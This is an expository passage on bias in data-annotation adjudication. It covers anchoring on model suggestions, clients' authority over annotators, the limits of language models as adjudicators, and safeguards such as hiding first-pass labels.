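The two parsers scored equally well against labels that reviewers had made by starting from a student's analysis, but each scored higher when reviewers had started from its own output. Each also scored higher when reviewers had started from the other parser's output, probably because the two have some tendencies in common.

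The fifth student then compared the versions without knowing their origin. This judge preferred the student-based version 74–85% of the time when a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser gave, which is good evidence that reviewers had let errors through. The figure was only 52–58% when both parsers gave the approved analysis, so much of what reviewers accepted in those cases may have been reasonable.

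Anchoring persisted even though the students had months of practice and the form required them to act on every word, if only to approve it. The student-based version was also reviewed with its labels visible, so the experiment compares two starting points, not a fully blind review with an unblinded one.

The effect varies in strength. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's suggestions and seemed less likely to accept its errors.

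Adjudicators usually see conflicting labels, which none of these experiments tested. The influence of two opposing labels may partly cancel out, but an adjudicator who sees a 2–1 split also knows which label has more support. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) include both anchoring and the pull of other people's judgements among the 12 biases in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*. They reviewed three years of papers from a crowdsourcing conference and found that such biases could affect the vast majority of studies, but researchers rarely assessed or reported them.

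### Authority over annotators

In commercial projects, the person who settles a dispute often also decides whether the annotators get paid. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). They conducted 24 interviews there and at other companies in the industry.

A reviewer in Buenos Aires said that questions annotators can't answer go to her, then to a team leader, then to the quality assurance department and finally to the client, who makes the final decision. At both companies, passing questions upwards was more common than discussing them with other annotators or measuring agreement. The reviewer recalled being sure of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been "wrong all along".

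Clients can have good reasons for their decisions. They know what the product is for, and annotators told the researchers that clear instructions made their work easier. If an insurer wants scratches and dents labelled separately, an annotator has little reason to overrule it. Deferring to clients is more troubling when the labels describe people.

For one project in Sofia, annotators marked the sex, age group and ethnicity of people in photographs. The client's instructions offered seven ethnicities, including Caucasian, Chinese and Latino. The annotator who managed the project said nobody had asked him any questions about it. Annotators would still have assigned one of the seven categories to anyone who fitted none of them, and could have agreed on every photograph. The founder said that when in doubt they would ask the client and usually "obey everything that they say".

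Annotators who object may not reach anyone who can change the rules. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, interviewed 43 data workers at an Argentine company and on three online platforms used in Venezuela. At the company, managers filtered workers' concerns, which hardly ever reached the client. Platform workers generally had no way to send feedback to clients. Some instructions included a warning that people who gave low-quality answers would be banned and not paid.

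One worker, Gonzalo, described labelling hateful posts for a client whose definition of hate differed from his own. He said the client wouldn't regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark his answer wrong if he labelled it hateful. A Latino annotator may understand the effect of that sentence better than the client does, but the client's answer becomes the reference label.

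Penalties can also remove the disagreement that adjudication depends on. Suppose Gonzalo flags such posts and two other annotators don't. If he learns that his answers count as errors, he has good reason to stop flagging them. If he does, the next batch will have three matching labels, and no one reviewing the conflicts will see his objection. Workers did share complaints in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, mostly to warn each other about faulty tasks and unreliable clients, but those complaints aren't recorded in any dataset.

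Later fieldwork in China found a similar hierarchy. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws on 16 interviews and nine weeks that one researcher spent working in an annotation centre. Reviewers, quality inspectors and the client's own staff checked the labels in turn, usually against a required accuracy above 95%. One worker said that accuracy "means meeting clients' requirements". Managers enforced the targets with pay deductions, suspensions and unpaid retraining. Workers sometimes accepted a machine's output as probably correct. A fuller study, *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*, followed in 2025.

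Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) describe a gap between data workers' perspectives and clients' expectations. They trace some social biases in the results to instructions that don't address how an annotator's background affects their judgement, so a team that blames only its annotators would miss this cause. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, argue more generally that some annotation problems are the researcher's responsibility.

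Interviews and observation can show how clients' decisions settle disputes, but not how many labels those decisions change. Counting them would require the annotators' labels from before and after a client's decision. Miceli and colleagues found that companies kept few records of who had made a decision or why.

### Language models as adjudicators

A language model acting as an adjudicator has no pay or seniority at stake. *The Consensus Trap* cites lower cost and much greater scale as reasons for using models as judges. The lower cost could let a team also review items on which annotators agreed, where shared bias goes unnoticed. After changing a guideline, the team could run the same model on every earlier dispute, which few teams could afford to have a person do.

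A model can also leave a better record than many human adjudicators do. The panel that Mishra and colleagues used gives each model's vote a fixed weight and breaks ties in a fixed order, so the same votes always produce the same label. The dataset includes the votes on each document. But the explanation comes from the highest-weighted model on the winning side, so it doesn't show why the other models voted as they did.

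Models can agree closely with people. Mishra and colleagues asked three reviewers to check a model panel's labels for 100 documents. The panel had labelled each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting it or irrelevant. It matched the reviewers' majority on 92 documents and individual reviewers on 87–96, while the reviewers matched one another on 85–93. But the reviewers could see the panel's labels, so anchoring may have raised their agreement with it. The panel was also labelling documents from scratch rather than settling disagreements, and a model that does well on ordinary items may do worse on those that people disagree about.

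Schroeder and colleagues avoided the anchoring problem by comparing models with workers who had seen no suggestions. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority label of these workers. Against workers who had seen its suggestions, it scored 0.79, although its labels hadn't changed. Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the majority of workers who had seen no suggestions but 0.62 against GPT-4, so two models that agree may share an interpretation that people don't. These are old models, and newer ones may match people better, but a team still can't treat a second model as an independent check.

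Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which a model's labels depended on the order of the choices in its instructions. If adjudication software always lists annotator A's label first and the model tends to choose the first option, A will win more disputes than the evidence justifies. Randomising the order would stop these errors from consistently favouring one annotator, but it wouldn't remove them. Running each dispute in both orders would show how often the order changes the model's decision, and a person could then settle those cases.

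Neither of these checks tests whether a model treats social groups consistently. Perspective rated "I saw his ass yesterday" far more toxic than the standard English version. A program could repeat those scores exactly every time and still be badly biased. To test a model adjudicator, a team could give it matched disputes that differ only in dialect or in the group mentioned, and compare its decisions. Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues did this, so their agreement figures don't show that a model would be fair to dialect speakers. *The Consensus Trap* warns that models struggle with cultural nuance, and that relying on them could make judgements more uniform.

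Models may also favour text written by other models, which matters when the items are chatbot answers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) examined language models as reviewers of scientific papers. Its follow-up with human reviewers used the 15 pairs in which the models had most strongly preferred an AI-written paper to a human-written one, so these pairs don't show how large the preference usually is.

Having a person approve the model's decisions is a common compromise, but it can lose both the model's speed and the person's independence. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. The workers with suggestions gave up much of their independence without clearly saving time.

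### Safeguards on adjudicators

Hiding the first-pass labels has the most direct experimental support, because people can't anchor on a label they can't see. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that results changed greatly in a follow-up study that withheld an automated judge's answers from annotators. That study also used a different sample, and its annotators agreed very little (alpha 0.14), so the change can't be attributed to hiding the answers.

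Hiding annotators' labels from the adjudicator can also hide the reasons behind them, which are often useful. HumanSignal, which sells annotation software, advises showing a senior reviewer both judgements and the reasons for them. A team can get an independent decision and still use those reasons by asking the adjudicator to decide first without the labels, then showing the labels and reasons and allowing a change. Recording both decisions would show how often seeing the labels changed the adjudicator's mind, and in which direction. To test whether the adjudicator is deferring to the annotators, the team could attach deliberately wrong labels to some items with known answers and count how many the adjudicator corrects.

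Hiding names is a safeguard against deference to rank. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a study in which participants saw other people's labels and reasons without identifiers, and Potato can hide annotators' names from adjudicators. Neither source tests whether hiding names changes decisions. Anonymity doesn't prevent anchoring, since the reviewers in the experiment by Berzak and colleagues were still anchored when they didn't know whose work they were reading. It also doesn't protect an annotator whose client sets the rules and the pay.

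A second adjudicator can expose the first one's personal views, but only if the two work independently. At the OntoNotes rates, a second adjudication would raise the average cost of an item from about 18 cents to 19.5 cents. This can be worth paying for because even experts can disagree. The medical experts, for example, barely agreed beyond chance on chatbots' errors. Adjudicators who share a bias will still agree, so the second should have a different background where possible.

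An adjudicator's decision is easier to challenge later if the reasons are written down. Writing reasons may also have made the crowd workers in MicroTalk more accurate, but that is weak evidence about adjudicators, who may just justify what they already believe. Teams should also ask for a reason when an adjudicator keeps a label, because if only changes need one, approving the existing label is less work.

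An adjudicator also needs the option to leave a case unresolved. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* recommends a category such as "uncertain", because people without one may choose at random or follow their biases. This advice comes from experience, not from a comparison of projects with and without the category. Crowd workers rarely called a dispute irresolvable when Schaekermann and colleagues let them, and the experiment didn't test whether the option reduced bias. The option can also fail if the instructions discourage its use. In one task that Miceli and Posada describe, workers assigned people in photographs to racial groups and could choose "ambiguous" only if they couldn't identify the person's race.
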